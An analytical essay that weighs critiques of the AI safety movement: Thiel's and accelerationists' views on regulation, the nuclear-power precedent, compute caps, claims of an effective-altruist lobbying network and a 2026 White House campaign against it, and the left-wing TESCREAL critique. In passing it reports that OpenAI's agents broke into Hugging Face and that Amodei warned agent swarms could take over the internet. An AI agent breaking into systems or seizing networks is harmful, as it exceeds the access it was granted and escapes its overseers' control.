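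Lichtenberg objects that this Antichrist looks just like the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies. That may explain why the theory appeals to Thiel, but he could have a financial interest and still be right. Lichtenberg's better objection is that if regulators serve the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular regulation is well designed. Yudkowsky, whom Thiel had once funded, told The Washington Post that, as he understood it, authorities from several denominations did not consider Thiel's view compatible with conventional Christian belief. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘* reprints his answer.

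### From fear to lasting control

The argument, which can be made without theology or thermodynamics, is that a new technology frightens people and officials respond with precautionary rules, which restrict it before anyone has proved that it does harm. The rules also prevent its benefits, which voters rarely miss because they never saw them. Later the fear fades, but the agency that enforces the rules remains, and its powers can be used for other purposes. *Reason* magazine compares Thiel's thinking on this last point to *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), in which the historian Robert Higgs argued that governments grow in emergencies and afterwards give back only part of what they took. Thiel's example is the Patriot Act, the American security law of 2001, which he blames for some of today's financial surveillance.

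Critics tend to treat these steps as one claim, but each needs its own evidence. Some fears are justified, so the lost benefits have to be weighed against the harm that the rules prevented, and prevented disasters are as hard to observe as medicines that were never invented. Even someone who is certain that AI is dangerous has reason to take the worry about lasting powers seriously, because it doesn't depend on the fear being false.

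### The nuclear precedent

Andreessen's main example is nuclear power. He writes that people invented the precautionary principle to prevent the spread of nuclear power, and calls this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. He gives no evidence that the principle began this way, but his example doesn't depend on the principle's origin.

The safety figures strongly support him. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* estimates how many people die early from accidents and air pollution for each terawatt-hour of electricity, roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. Coal kills about 25, oil 18, gas 3 and nuclear 0.03, which puts nuclear level with wind and solar. The nuclear figure assumes 433 deaths from the Chernobyl accident and 2,314 from Fukushima, spread over all the nuclear electricity generated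 from 1965 to 2021. People dispute such tolls, but even if the true number were fifty times as large, nuclear would still have killed fewer people per terawatt-hour than gas. The coal figure is probably too low, because it comes from European plants with good pollution controls.

By these estimates, a large reactor that produces eight terawatt-hours a year in place of coal prevents about 200 early deaths annually. If fear stopped such reactors and utilities burned coal instead, many people died as a result. But nuclear power's safety record comes from a closely regulated industry, so it can't show how many people a loosely regulated one would have killed.

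It is harder to show that fear stopped the reactors. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) argues that policy was to blame. American plants finished in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s the same types routinely took 150 to 200. Construction costs rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity to nearly $11,000, in 2010 dollars. The best-documented cause Pielke gives is that rules changed during construction. Federal guides to acceptable design and building practice grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident. The median cost of reactors under construction at the time and finished later was 2.8 times that of reactors finished before the accident.

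Pielke takes many of these numbers from Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, which collected data on 349 reactors and concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler disagree in *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"*. They point out that the study uses "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, a large part of the bill when building takes a decade. They also say that the study understates French costs, and that South Korea is the only country in it where construction got cheaper in the modern era, based on figures from the country's own nuclear utility that were not independently audited. They accept that the accident raised costs, partly through regulation, but note that 40 per cent of American reactor cancellations came before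 it.

Some of nuclear power's problems began even earlier. Nuclear plant costs rose by 15 to 20 per cent in the year to March 1968, partly because labour, materials and borrowing had become more expensive, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs*. The society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* recounts that utilities deferred about half of all nuclear projects in the second half of 1974 because their finances were worsening and they expected to sell less electricity. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, finds that construction costs rose 190 per cent among reactors begun from 1967 on and finished before the Three Mile Island accident.

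That rise doesn't show that regulators were blameless, because it happened in the same years that the design guides multiplied. Adding interest, as Koomey and colleagues want, would also increase the estimated cost of any delay that regulators caused. Changing rules probably did a great deal of damage to an industry that was already in difficulty. Some of the pressure for stricter rules came from people who didn't oppose reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and by 1974 supporters and critics of the industry agreed that different agencies should do the two jobs, according to the history published by the NRC, the regulator that Congress then created. The NRC can still order changes to a half-built plant, which fits the critics' claim that such powers last.

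Other countries' experience with nuclear power fits the accelerationist argument poorly. France usually finished its standard reactors in 65 to 90 months. South Korea built one design repeatedly and, by its own figures, cut the cost per kilowatt by about 40 per cent between its first reactor and its latest. China also reports large savings. Pielke notes that the successful programmes all had centralised authority, usually in a state-owned company, while American utilities bought dozens of designs from competing manufacturers and learned little from one plant to the next. The United States had the variation that Jezos and bayeslord recommend, and that variation was part of the problem. Accelerationists could answer that the American market was never free. Even so, the precedent is stronger evidence against unpredictable rules than against planning or strict rules that builders know in advance.

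### Friends of technology who fear one kind

Supporters of AI safety reply that their critics are wrong to see them as opponents of technology. Leicht, in *The Devil You Know*, calls AI safety advocates "perhaps the least left-aligned, most pro-technology camp" among the adversaries of the "tech right", the technologists and investors allied with Trump. The early history supports this. Yudkowsky founded his institute to speed AI up, and Bostrom helped found an association in 1998 to promote using technology to enhance humans. Andreessen, who would like to see 50 billion people on Earth, accuses his enemies of wanting fewer people and less energy. That description doesn't fit longtermists, who give great weight to the people who might live in the future.

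Many people in the field would also accept much of what Thiel says about reactors. Founders Pledge, a charity adviser with roots in effective altruism, has recommended climate donations to groups that promote advanced nuclear power. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, announced a fund of at least $120 million for economic growth and scientific progress. Most proposals for AI safety rules, such as testing and reporting requirements, apply to the few companies that train the most capable models. They don't cover weather forecasting or spam filters, so Thiel's phrase about stopping all science does not describe them accurately.

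The tech right attacks the AI safety movement more than it attacks people who dislike technology in general. Leicht attributes this partly to the movement's own mistakes and overreach, and partly to politics. Powerful Republicans worry about jobs and about children's use of chatbots, so attacking those worries would start a fight inside the party. No Republican senator belongs to the AI safety movement, so attacking it carries less political risk. This is Leicht's inference about motives, and it doesn't settle whether the charge is true.

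The founders' enthusiasm for technology doesn't settle the question either. People who love technology can still propose rules that stifle it, and many people who campaigned against nuclear reactors in the 1970s also thought they were opposing one unusually dangerous technology. A better test is to compare AI safety proposals with the pattern of earlier campaigns.

### Pauses and limits on computing power

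The 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. This fits the start of the critics' pattern, since the pause was a precaution against harm not yet proved. It partly fits the end too. The pause was meant to be short, though a critic could fairly say that "at least" leaves room for extensions. But the signatories also wanted new regulatory authorities to oversee and track highly capable AI systems and large pools of computing power, and nothing suggests that those authorities would close when the pause ended.

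A limit on computing power fits even better. In 2023 Yudkowsky, who thought the letter asked for too little, called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. Under his proposal, governments would track the specialised chips, cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and lower the cap as training methods improved.

The last part matters most for the charge. Suppose the ceiling is 100 units and researchers find a method that needs half as much computing for the same result. A developer can now do with 100 units what used to take 200, so the regulator has to cut the ceiling to 50 to keep models where they were. After two more such discoveries, the ceiling is 12.5. Each cut brings smaller companies under the rule, then university laboratories, and perhaps eventually people with a few good machines at home. The authority's reach grows even if every official is honest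 and wants no more power. The authority would also have to cover the whole world, since developers could otherwise move, and it would delay some useful systems along with the dangerous ones. Accelerationists and Thiel are describing a real feature of this policy, whether or not one accepts the talk of the Antichrist.

Defenders of such limits can also point to nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, sends inspectors to check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, and it has not become a world government. But chips have far more everyday uses than enriched uranium, so inspectors of computing would have many more people to watch. Legislators could meet part of the objection by setting an expiry date or publishing the conditions for lifting the ceiling. Even a permanent inspectorate is a small burden if Yudkowsky is right that the alternative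 is extinction, but if he is wrong, the harm could resemble that of not building the reactors.

Safety advocates' political allies could also make the charge truer than it is now. Leicht writes that some advocates are excited about populist politicians who have proposed safety measures. He suspects that those politicians, once in charge, would restrict ordinary uses of AI to protect jobs and would understand the technology less well than the people they replaced.

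## The view that AI safety is a political campaign by effective altruists

Some critics think that people who want to pause AI or cap computing power have more money, staff and allies in Congress than they admit. They believe a few wealthy effective altruists have built a network that trains people, pays for research and times its warnings to win regulation. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, calls this network the "Doomer Industrial Complex". A doomer is someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity. In September 2026, officials in the Trump administration adopted the accusation and began to attack effective altruism by name.

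### Sacks's case

Sacks co-hosts *All-In*, a podcast popular with technology investors, and spent the first year of Trump's second term as the president's AI "czar". Fortune (2025) reported that he blamed widespread distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by effective altruist billionaires, rather than on worries about jobs or privacy. He said people like Sam Bankman-Fried had helped fund it. Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was EA's best-known donor before his conviction for fraud.

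The suspicion is older than Sacks's phrase. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying, through a nonprofit, for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Congress was starting to consider AI legislation, so a foundation with strong views on extinction risk was helping to staff some of the offices that would work on it.

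Critics have since added earlier and later stages to the story. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Ben Goertzel, 2026) starts with career advice. Goertzel, an AI researcher who hopes to build AGI, points out that the EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours has for years told bright young people to take jobs at the leading AI companies and change them from within. Scholarships and fellowships then support some of these people, and grants support institutes that publish forecasts of disaster. When something alarming happens, the critics say, the network has a letter, a spokesman and a bill ready.

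Much of the evidence for this view is public. Scribner (2026) writes in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and that Time magazine found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* accuses the movement of winning praise for its work on global poverty and then steering recruits towards AI doom. That is a complaint about candour, and recruits who joined to fight malaria might well share it. But the funding alone doesn't show whether donors decide what the people they support say, or when they say it.

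Critics also attribute two hard-to-reconcile motives to the network. In Sacks's account, the billionaires' motive is mainly ideological, since they fear AI and want to stop it. Others allege a commercial motive. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by April 2026, super PACs (political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections) backed by Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies in technology were accusing "doomers" of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype, are among the most influential donors to AI safety, and both invested early in Anthropic. Anthropic answers that good governance means more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

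The conflict of interest is real, but it doesn't favour a halt. An early investor in Anthropic would probably gain from rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow, but would lose a great deal if governments stopped everyone from training better models. Connor Williams (2026), who wants a halt, argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies to threaten them and too open to handing the future to AI, and that humanists should take over the campaign. Sacks looks at much the same investments and friendships but concludes that EA is a threat to the industry.

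### From the Pentagon to the "hoax"

The administration's dispute with Anthropic predates its dispute with effective altruism. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted freer use of the company's models, and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then tried to label the company a security risk, and the government temporarily banned one of its more advanced models, according to *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

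Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, attributed the dispute to ideology. He complained that effective altruism's "sanctimonious rhetoric" served to "strong arm the United States military into submission" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). The disagreement was about who decides how a customer may use a supplier's product. A company with no effective altruists on its staff could have set the same limits because it feared lawsuits or a revolt by its engineers.

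For a while the administration seemed to be moving towards oversight. In May the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House, and officials planned a 90-day review of the most capable models before release. Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was too long in AI and that China would catch up, and Trump weakened the plan (Basu, 2026, *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*). Sacks had left the White House by then, though he still co-chairs the president's science council, on which Andreessen also sits.

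In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A week later about 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the government to slow the automation of AI research. On 8 September a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In a note quoted in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), he wrote that those who develop AI "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. More than a hundred million people reportedly saw the note within a day.

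The *All-In* hosts devoted much of their next episode to the idea that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", an operation to manipulate the public. They linked it to the coming midterm elections and to the threat that freely available models pose to companies like Anthropic. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated".

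On Saturday 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. He cited the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing ability to build its successors, and worried that a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with him that weekend, although OpenAI was one of the backers of the super PACs that had been attacking "doomers". Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for a slowdown.

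Trump answered on Monday 14 September in a series of posts on Truth Social, his social network. He called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He compared the warnings with climate change, the Russia investigation, Ukraine and his two impeachments, and called himself the "Hoax Buster". The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at an *All-In* conference. Trump told the audience over the speaker that the robots would not take over. Vance and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, backed him, while Democrats called on Congress to act, according to Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*.

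One of Trump's posts is hard to reconcile with Sacks's theory that the companies want regulation because they would profit from it. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would have that effect, the companies would not profit from them. Both men could still be right if Amodei and Altman had misjudged their own interests, but neither Trump nor Sacks seems to have said so.

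### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

Trump's posts were about AI, Anthropic and the Democrats, but the Defense Department named effective altruism. It posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X that week and promised that the United States would stay "AI DOMINANT". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". By 17 September the attacks were part of a wider series of pro-AI memes in which the administration cast effective altruists as the enemy, a series that Gold (2026) described in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*.

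A week later Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, revealed a memo circulating inside the White House. A political adviser to Trump who works outside the White House had written it for Trump to read. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", the adviser named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, whose husband once led a philanthropy that worked on AI safety.

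Parts of the memo are hostile descriptions of things many effective altruists do believe. They tend to think that a child's life is worth the same in Malawi as in Michigan, which is why so much of their early money went abroad. Some of them worry about shrimp, since people kill enormous numbers of them and they may be able to suffer. Longtermists give weight to people who don't yet exist. But the adviser added the word "over". People can donate to shrimp welfare without valuing shrimp above families.

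The memo wrongly puts Amodei at the foundation of the movement. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started it in 2009 with a pledge to give at least a tenth of one's income to effective charities. Amodei says he is not a member, and his sister told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the movement's label. Time still found ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders, and a company can owe a good deal to a movement whose label its founders reject. The adviser also mentioned Bankman-Fried and listed abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", but did not connect any of these issues to either man.

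Effective altruism is vulnerable to this kind of attack. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of effective altruists leaned left, 75 per cent were white and nearly 69 per cent were men, with an average age of about 32. Curi and Caputo report that people around Trump saw Anthropic as full of Biden-era liberals and strange Californians. A senior official told them that the White House had once advised against a meeting between Trump and Amodei because "Dario's a little too weird". The movement also has Democratic critics. One, a donor with money in an AI company, told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists believe is crazy and dangerous.

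### The accord of 29 September

Five days after news of the memo came out, Amodei signed a document on AI safety, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Trump at the White House. Its six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here just means AI. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the new term.

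In the one-page accord, the companies promise "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). No court can enforce a moral obligation, so for now the companies are responsible for their own compliance.

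Trump had hardly changed his position on regulation, though this looks like a reversal because two weeks earlier he had written that AI needed no guardrail except himself. The accord requires little of the companies and nothing of Congress, and it let Trump claim credit for dealing with a problem he had called imaginary. Sacks could therefore praise it, and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Amodei called it only "a start". The text allows both readings because it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations".

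Trump also had reasons to appear to be acting. Midterm elections were five weeks away, AI had become a political liability, and the companies had just had their worst run of safety failures so far. In May, his officials had considered reviewing new models, so they had never been as united as the posts suggested. But none of them has publicly explained the change, and Trump did not take back the word "hoax".

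On 8 October Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" instead of "Super Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!" *Trump declares new 'enemy' of the White House* (De La Garza, 2026) reproduces the post. Stanciuc (2026), in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence'*, points out that the order on terminology binds only federal agencies. The courts limit how far a president can press newspapers and companies to follow it.

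### The Stanford Review's investigation

Justin Wang's *INVESTIGATION* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to show that effective altruists acted in concert. The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded, published it on 29 October. Wang alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. He says effective altruists used the Hugging Face break-in, the July letter and Coxon's resignation to gain undue influence over the debate. His evidence is a series of links between people, organisations and money, most of them from public records, and the links show different things.

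Wang first points to how quickly Congress acted. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 21 July, and on 23 July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, citing the break-in as justification. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended version of his FRONTIER Act the same day. Two days is very little time to write a bill, so Lieu's office may well have had a draft already, and Obernolte was revising an existing bill. But legislators who care about a subject often prepare in advance and wait for an event that makes other people care too, and these two had led the House's task force on AI in 2024.

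Anthropic also ranks second among the sources of Lieu's campaign contributions for 2025–26 and first among Obernolte's. Companies can't legally give to federal candidates, so these rankings combine donations from employees and company political committees. The donations show that people at Anthropic want these two men in Congress, and may also make the men more willing to listen to them. To show that the money bought the bills, Wang would need evidence that either man changed his position after receiving it, or that Anthropic helped write the text.

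Coordination is certain only for the letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, because its organisers announced it. The letter had 1,300 signatures from competing companies and "organizational support" from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Wang claims that effective altruists were behind the two nonprofits, and the evidence for this is mostly biographical.

Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the EA Forum since 2015 and spoke at an EA conference in 2016. He is also a senior adviser to the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. He is therefore a long-standing member of the EA movement, or at least close to it. Wang adds that Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. But Hedley worked there from 2024 to 2025, after FTX collapsed in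 2022, so the grant is part of Longview's history and isn't evidence about the letter.

The case against Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, is weaker. He once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder, Jason Crawford, Wang calls a fellow effective altruist. The institute exists to promote technological progress, so it is an unlikely place for someone seeking a slowdown to have worked. In April 2026 Adler also gave money to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, which gets most of its funds from the nonprofit Public First, which gets most of its own from Anthropic. The donation links Adler's politics to Anthropic's, but the money went from him to the committee, so it doesn't show that Anthropic was paying him. Both he and Hedley used to work at OpenAI, which may explain better than these ties why they could reach employees of AI companies.

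Encode's link is a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away Tallinn's money and appears on Encode's published list of supporters. A grant usually shows that a donor liked what an organisation was doing and wanted more of it. Donors can attach conditions, though, and an organisation that hopes for another grant may guess what would please them without being told. Those are fair worries about any charity with a few large backers. A grant agreement that mentioned the letter would be evidence that the fund directed Encode, but Wang relies only on the fact that the fund supported it.

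Links like these are easy to find in a small field with a few big funders. Suppose that someone who works on AI safety has a 30 per cent chance of having each of five connections to effective altruism: a past job, a grant, a forum account, a conference talk and a shared political donation. If the chances are independent, 83 per cent of people in the field will have at least one. An investigator could then trace most organisers back to the movement, whether or not anyone had planned anything. These figures are invented, but real people also have connections through their employers' donors and founders, which Wang counts too.

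The word "premeditated" is accurate in a weaker sense, because people were campaigning for a slowdown before the break-in made it popular. On 9 July, before anyone outside knew of the break-in, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a plan for an international deal in which the United States and China would accept a "verified slowdown". The plan aimed to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. But the campaigners were working in public, and OpenAI's own agents carried out the break-in. Wang shows that many of the campaigners know one another and share funders. None of these links shows that a donor gave an instruction, or that the legislators, the letter's organisers and Coxon agreed on a schedule.

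### Coxon's resignation

Goertzel's essay contains the fullest case that Coxon was part of a plan. In 2021, before he worked on large language models, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from two EA funds. In 2022 he reportedly received $20,159 from a scholarship programme that Moskovitz's foundation funded for work on the long-term future. Goertzel attributes the figure to the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings, but also calls it "online gossip", because the records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public.

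If the scholarship is real, Coxon was already worried about AI before he spent three years training models at OpenAI and then a few months at most at Anthropic, and he was still worried when he left. Many people took from the news that he was a programmer who became frightened by what he saw at work. Readers could reasonably have wanted to know about his earlier worries. They would make him a less independent witness to the danger, though not necessarily a worse witness to what his colleagues believe.

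Goertzel guesses that the timing "probably" wasn't much of a coincidence. Coxon reportedly left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, which makes greed an unlikely motive. But if he wanted to be heard before the midterms, he would also have had to leave before November, so giving up the shares fits a political plan as well as it fits alarm. Goertzel thinks Coxon's fear is sincere. Coxon has also been open about his aims. He told Time that he hoped to explain to the public what the next few years would bring, and *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) reports that he argued for a slowdown at Stanford in November.

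### Campaigning on the other side

Opponents of AI regulation also have a network. Sacks has endorsed a midterm operation that has more than $100 million to advance Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who want tougher rules. Sacks, Andreessen and the *All-In* host David Friedberg, all technology investors, sit on the president's science council. The White House spokesman Kush Desai defends these close ties, saying that Trump's open communication with technology leaders has widened America's lead.

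There is also some evidence of paid messages. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, an investigation by a watchdog site critical of the industry, found more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to share a series of articles over more than a year. Some of the articles defended chip sales to China, and others attacked "AI doomers". Most posts carried no sign of sponsorship. One did, and it named Build American AI, a group connected with Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

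The evidence here also varies in strength. The claim is qualified with "probably", and one labelled advertisement doesn't prove who paid for the rest. But paying for a particular post is much closer to directing what is said than helping to fund an organisation's running costs, because the buyer chooses the message. If Wang had found that kind of payment behind the July letter, the Stanford Review's case would be far stronger. If shared donors and old jobs were enough to prove a conspiracy, they would prove one among Sacks's friends at least as easily.

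### What the labels do

A label like "hoax" accuses people of lying rather than of being mistaken. Amodei made a prediction about swarms of agents and the internet, and gave a date for it. Someone who doubted it could ask how many computers share the same weaknesses, how quickly their owners repair them, and whether the agents could get enough computing power to keep going. These questions are hard, and the answers might well embarrass Amodei. Trump could skip them because he treated the prediction as made up.

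The word "hoax" also connects AI with things Trump's supporters already resent. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, writes that Trump recast a long and complicated debate in the "partisan grammar" of his movement, with its hoaxes, conspiracies and traitors. A voter who believes the Russia investigation was a fraud can dismiss AI risk as another hoax without learning what an AI agent is. The comparison with climate change works the same way, and also draws on suspicion of experts who tell people what they can't have.

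Calling someone a "doomer" treats their forecast about AI as a matter of temperament. The label covers both people who are sure that AI will kill everyone and people who put the chance at 5 per cent and want audits. It even covers Amodei, whose business is selling AI and who often describes its benefits. Sacks's longer phrase echoes President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about the "military-industrial complex" and suggests that people who worry about AI profit from doing so. Some do have salaries that depend on these concerns, but many people who build AI are paid much more to build it.

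Some critics call the companies that want to slow down together a cartel, a label with more substance than the others. A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown would be something like that. Lawyers would have to consider whether it broke competition law, and smaller companies could fairly ask who benefits. But an agreement to limit output may still be a good idea. For example, fishing fleets that agree to catch less may prevent the fish stock from collapsing.

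Safety advocates also use labels that encourage readers to distrust opponents' arguments before hearing them. Model Republic, for example, calls Build American AI a "dark-money group", meaning one that doesn't have to name its donors. Public First has a similar legal form, although Anthropic announced its own donation to it.

Forlini interprets the attacks on effective altruism as an attempt to discredit a much wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. This is an inference about motive, but it would explain why officials targeted a small, unfamiliar movement when Altman, Musk and many members of Congress were saying similar things. According to Basu's account of the *All-In* network, people inside the AI companies worry that any warning about catastrophe will come to sound like opposition to Trump, and that Republicans who privately share the concern will then find it risky to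 say so.

Labels can also constrain the people who use them. If an AI takeover is a hoax, outside evaluators have little reason to look for signs of one. An official who now wants the companies to take the accord seriously has to explain what the four layers of controls are for, and an honest explanation would include some of the dangers that Trump told his followers were invented.

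## The view that AI safety descends from eugenics and distracts from present harms

Effective altruism had critics on the left long before the Trump administration noticed it. Some of them say that the movement behind AI safety descends from eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children, and that it still ranks people by intelligence. Many also say that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is harming now. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

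These critics still opposed effective altruism after Trump's attacks. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, treats Sacks's story as a conspiracy theory and scoffs at Breitbart News for blaming "far-left" Silicon Valley billionaires, who he thinks don't exist. But he thinks effective altruism's excesses are far worse than the alarm about AI that annoyed Trump. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that the Silicon Valley elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build.

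Émile Torres attacked from the same side that September in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026). Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and fears that its stock market listing will send billions of dollars to effective altruism (EA), which Torres describes as a cult. Sacks also sees Anthropic as an effective altruist company, but he thinks the movement wants to stop AI, while Torres holds it partly responsible for the race to build AI.

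### The seven parts of TESCREAL

Torres, a philosopher, spent about a decade in the movement before turning against it. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. In April 2024 they published "The TESCREAL Bundle" in the online journal First Monday to explain why so many companies want to build AGI. A summary of the paper by Jaiswal (2025), also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, lists their sources as statements by leading figures, investigative reporting on organisations and their money, and histories of eugenics and related movements.

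The acronym lists the seven ideologies in roughly the order they appeared, and Torres explains each in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Transhumanism, which Torres calls the backbone of the bundle, is the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves. Brennan writes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that transhumanists hope, for example, to live indefinitely or to echolocate like bats.

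The Extropians were the first organised transhumanists. According to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on Ben Goertzel's website, they came together through a magazine, then an email list in 1991 and a conference in 1994. The essay describes the creed of their leading thinker, Max More, as roughly a mix of Ayn Rand's individualism and Nietzsche's wish to go beyond ordinary morality. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part in the movement.

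Singularitarians expect technological progress to become too fast for people to comprehend, perhaps because AI systems will improve themselves. They hope that great abundance will follow. Cosmists look further ahead. In his cosmist manifesto, Goertzel predicts that people will merge with machines, that some will upload their minds to computers, and that our descendants will learn to engineer space and time.

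The last three are rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009, and Torres describes the community that grew around it as people trying to optimise their own reasoning. Effective altruists then applied similar tools, such as multiplying the size of a benefit by its probability, to doing good. In the early 2010s some of them noticed how many people might live in the future, which led to longtermism.

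### From eugenics to AI safety

Gebru and Torres divide the history of eugenics into two waves. The first began with the English scientist Francis Galton in the nineteenth century. Its supporters encouraged people with traits they admired to have more children and tried to stop people they considered unfit from having any. American states sterilised tens of thousands of people, more than 20,000 of them in California. The second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering raised the prospect of improving people within a single generation.

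The main link between the waves is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In 1962 he warned that civilisation was becoming "dysgenic", meaning that the population's inherited qualities were getting worse. Forty years later, Bostrom considered the same possibility in a paper on existential risks, writing that if clever people went on having fewer children than others, humans might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species".

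This passage, which Torres quotes at length, is the closest match between the ideas of eugenics and AI safety in the whole argument. Bostrom took up a question that eugenicists had asked, but he did not share their alarm. He went on to say that IQ scores had risen greatly over the previous century, and that natural evolution was too slow for the problem to matter before other changes overtook it.

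The links from transhumanism to AI safety are mostly people and money. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and later wrote *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky's institute was the first to work on the dangers of superintelligent AI. Jaan Tallinn invested early in DeepMind and co-founded two existential risk organisations. According to Torres, longtermists created the field of AI safety because AGI could either deliver the transhumanist utopia or destroy everyone who might have lived in it.

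Gebru and Torres think the movement to build AGI inherited both its vision of utopia and its prejudices from eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, lists racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism as attitudes that remain widespread in the movement. One piece of evidence is an email that Bostrom sent to the Extropian list in the 1990s, in which he used a racial slur and wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologised in 2023 after Torres found the email, but Torres says he did not take back the claim about intelligence. Torres also cites a former effective altruist's report in Vox that leaders of effective altruism had tested a scorecard that deducted points from members with IQs below 120.

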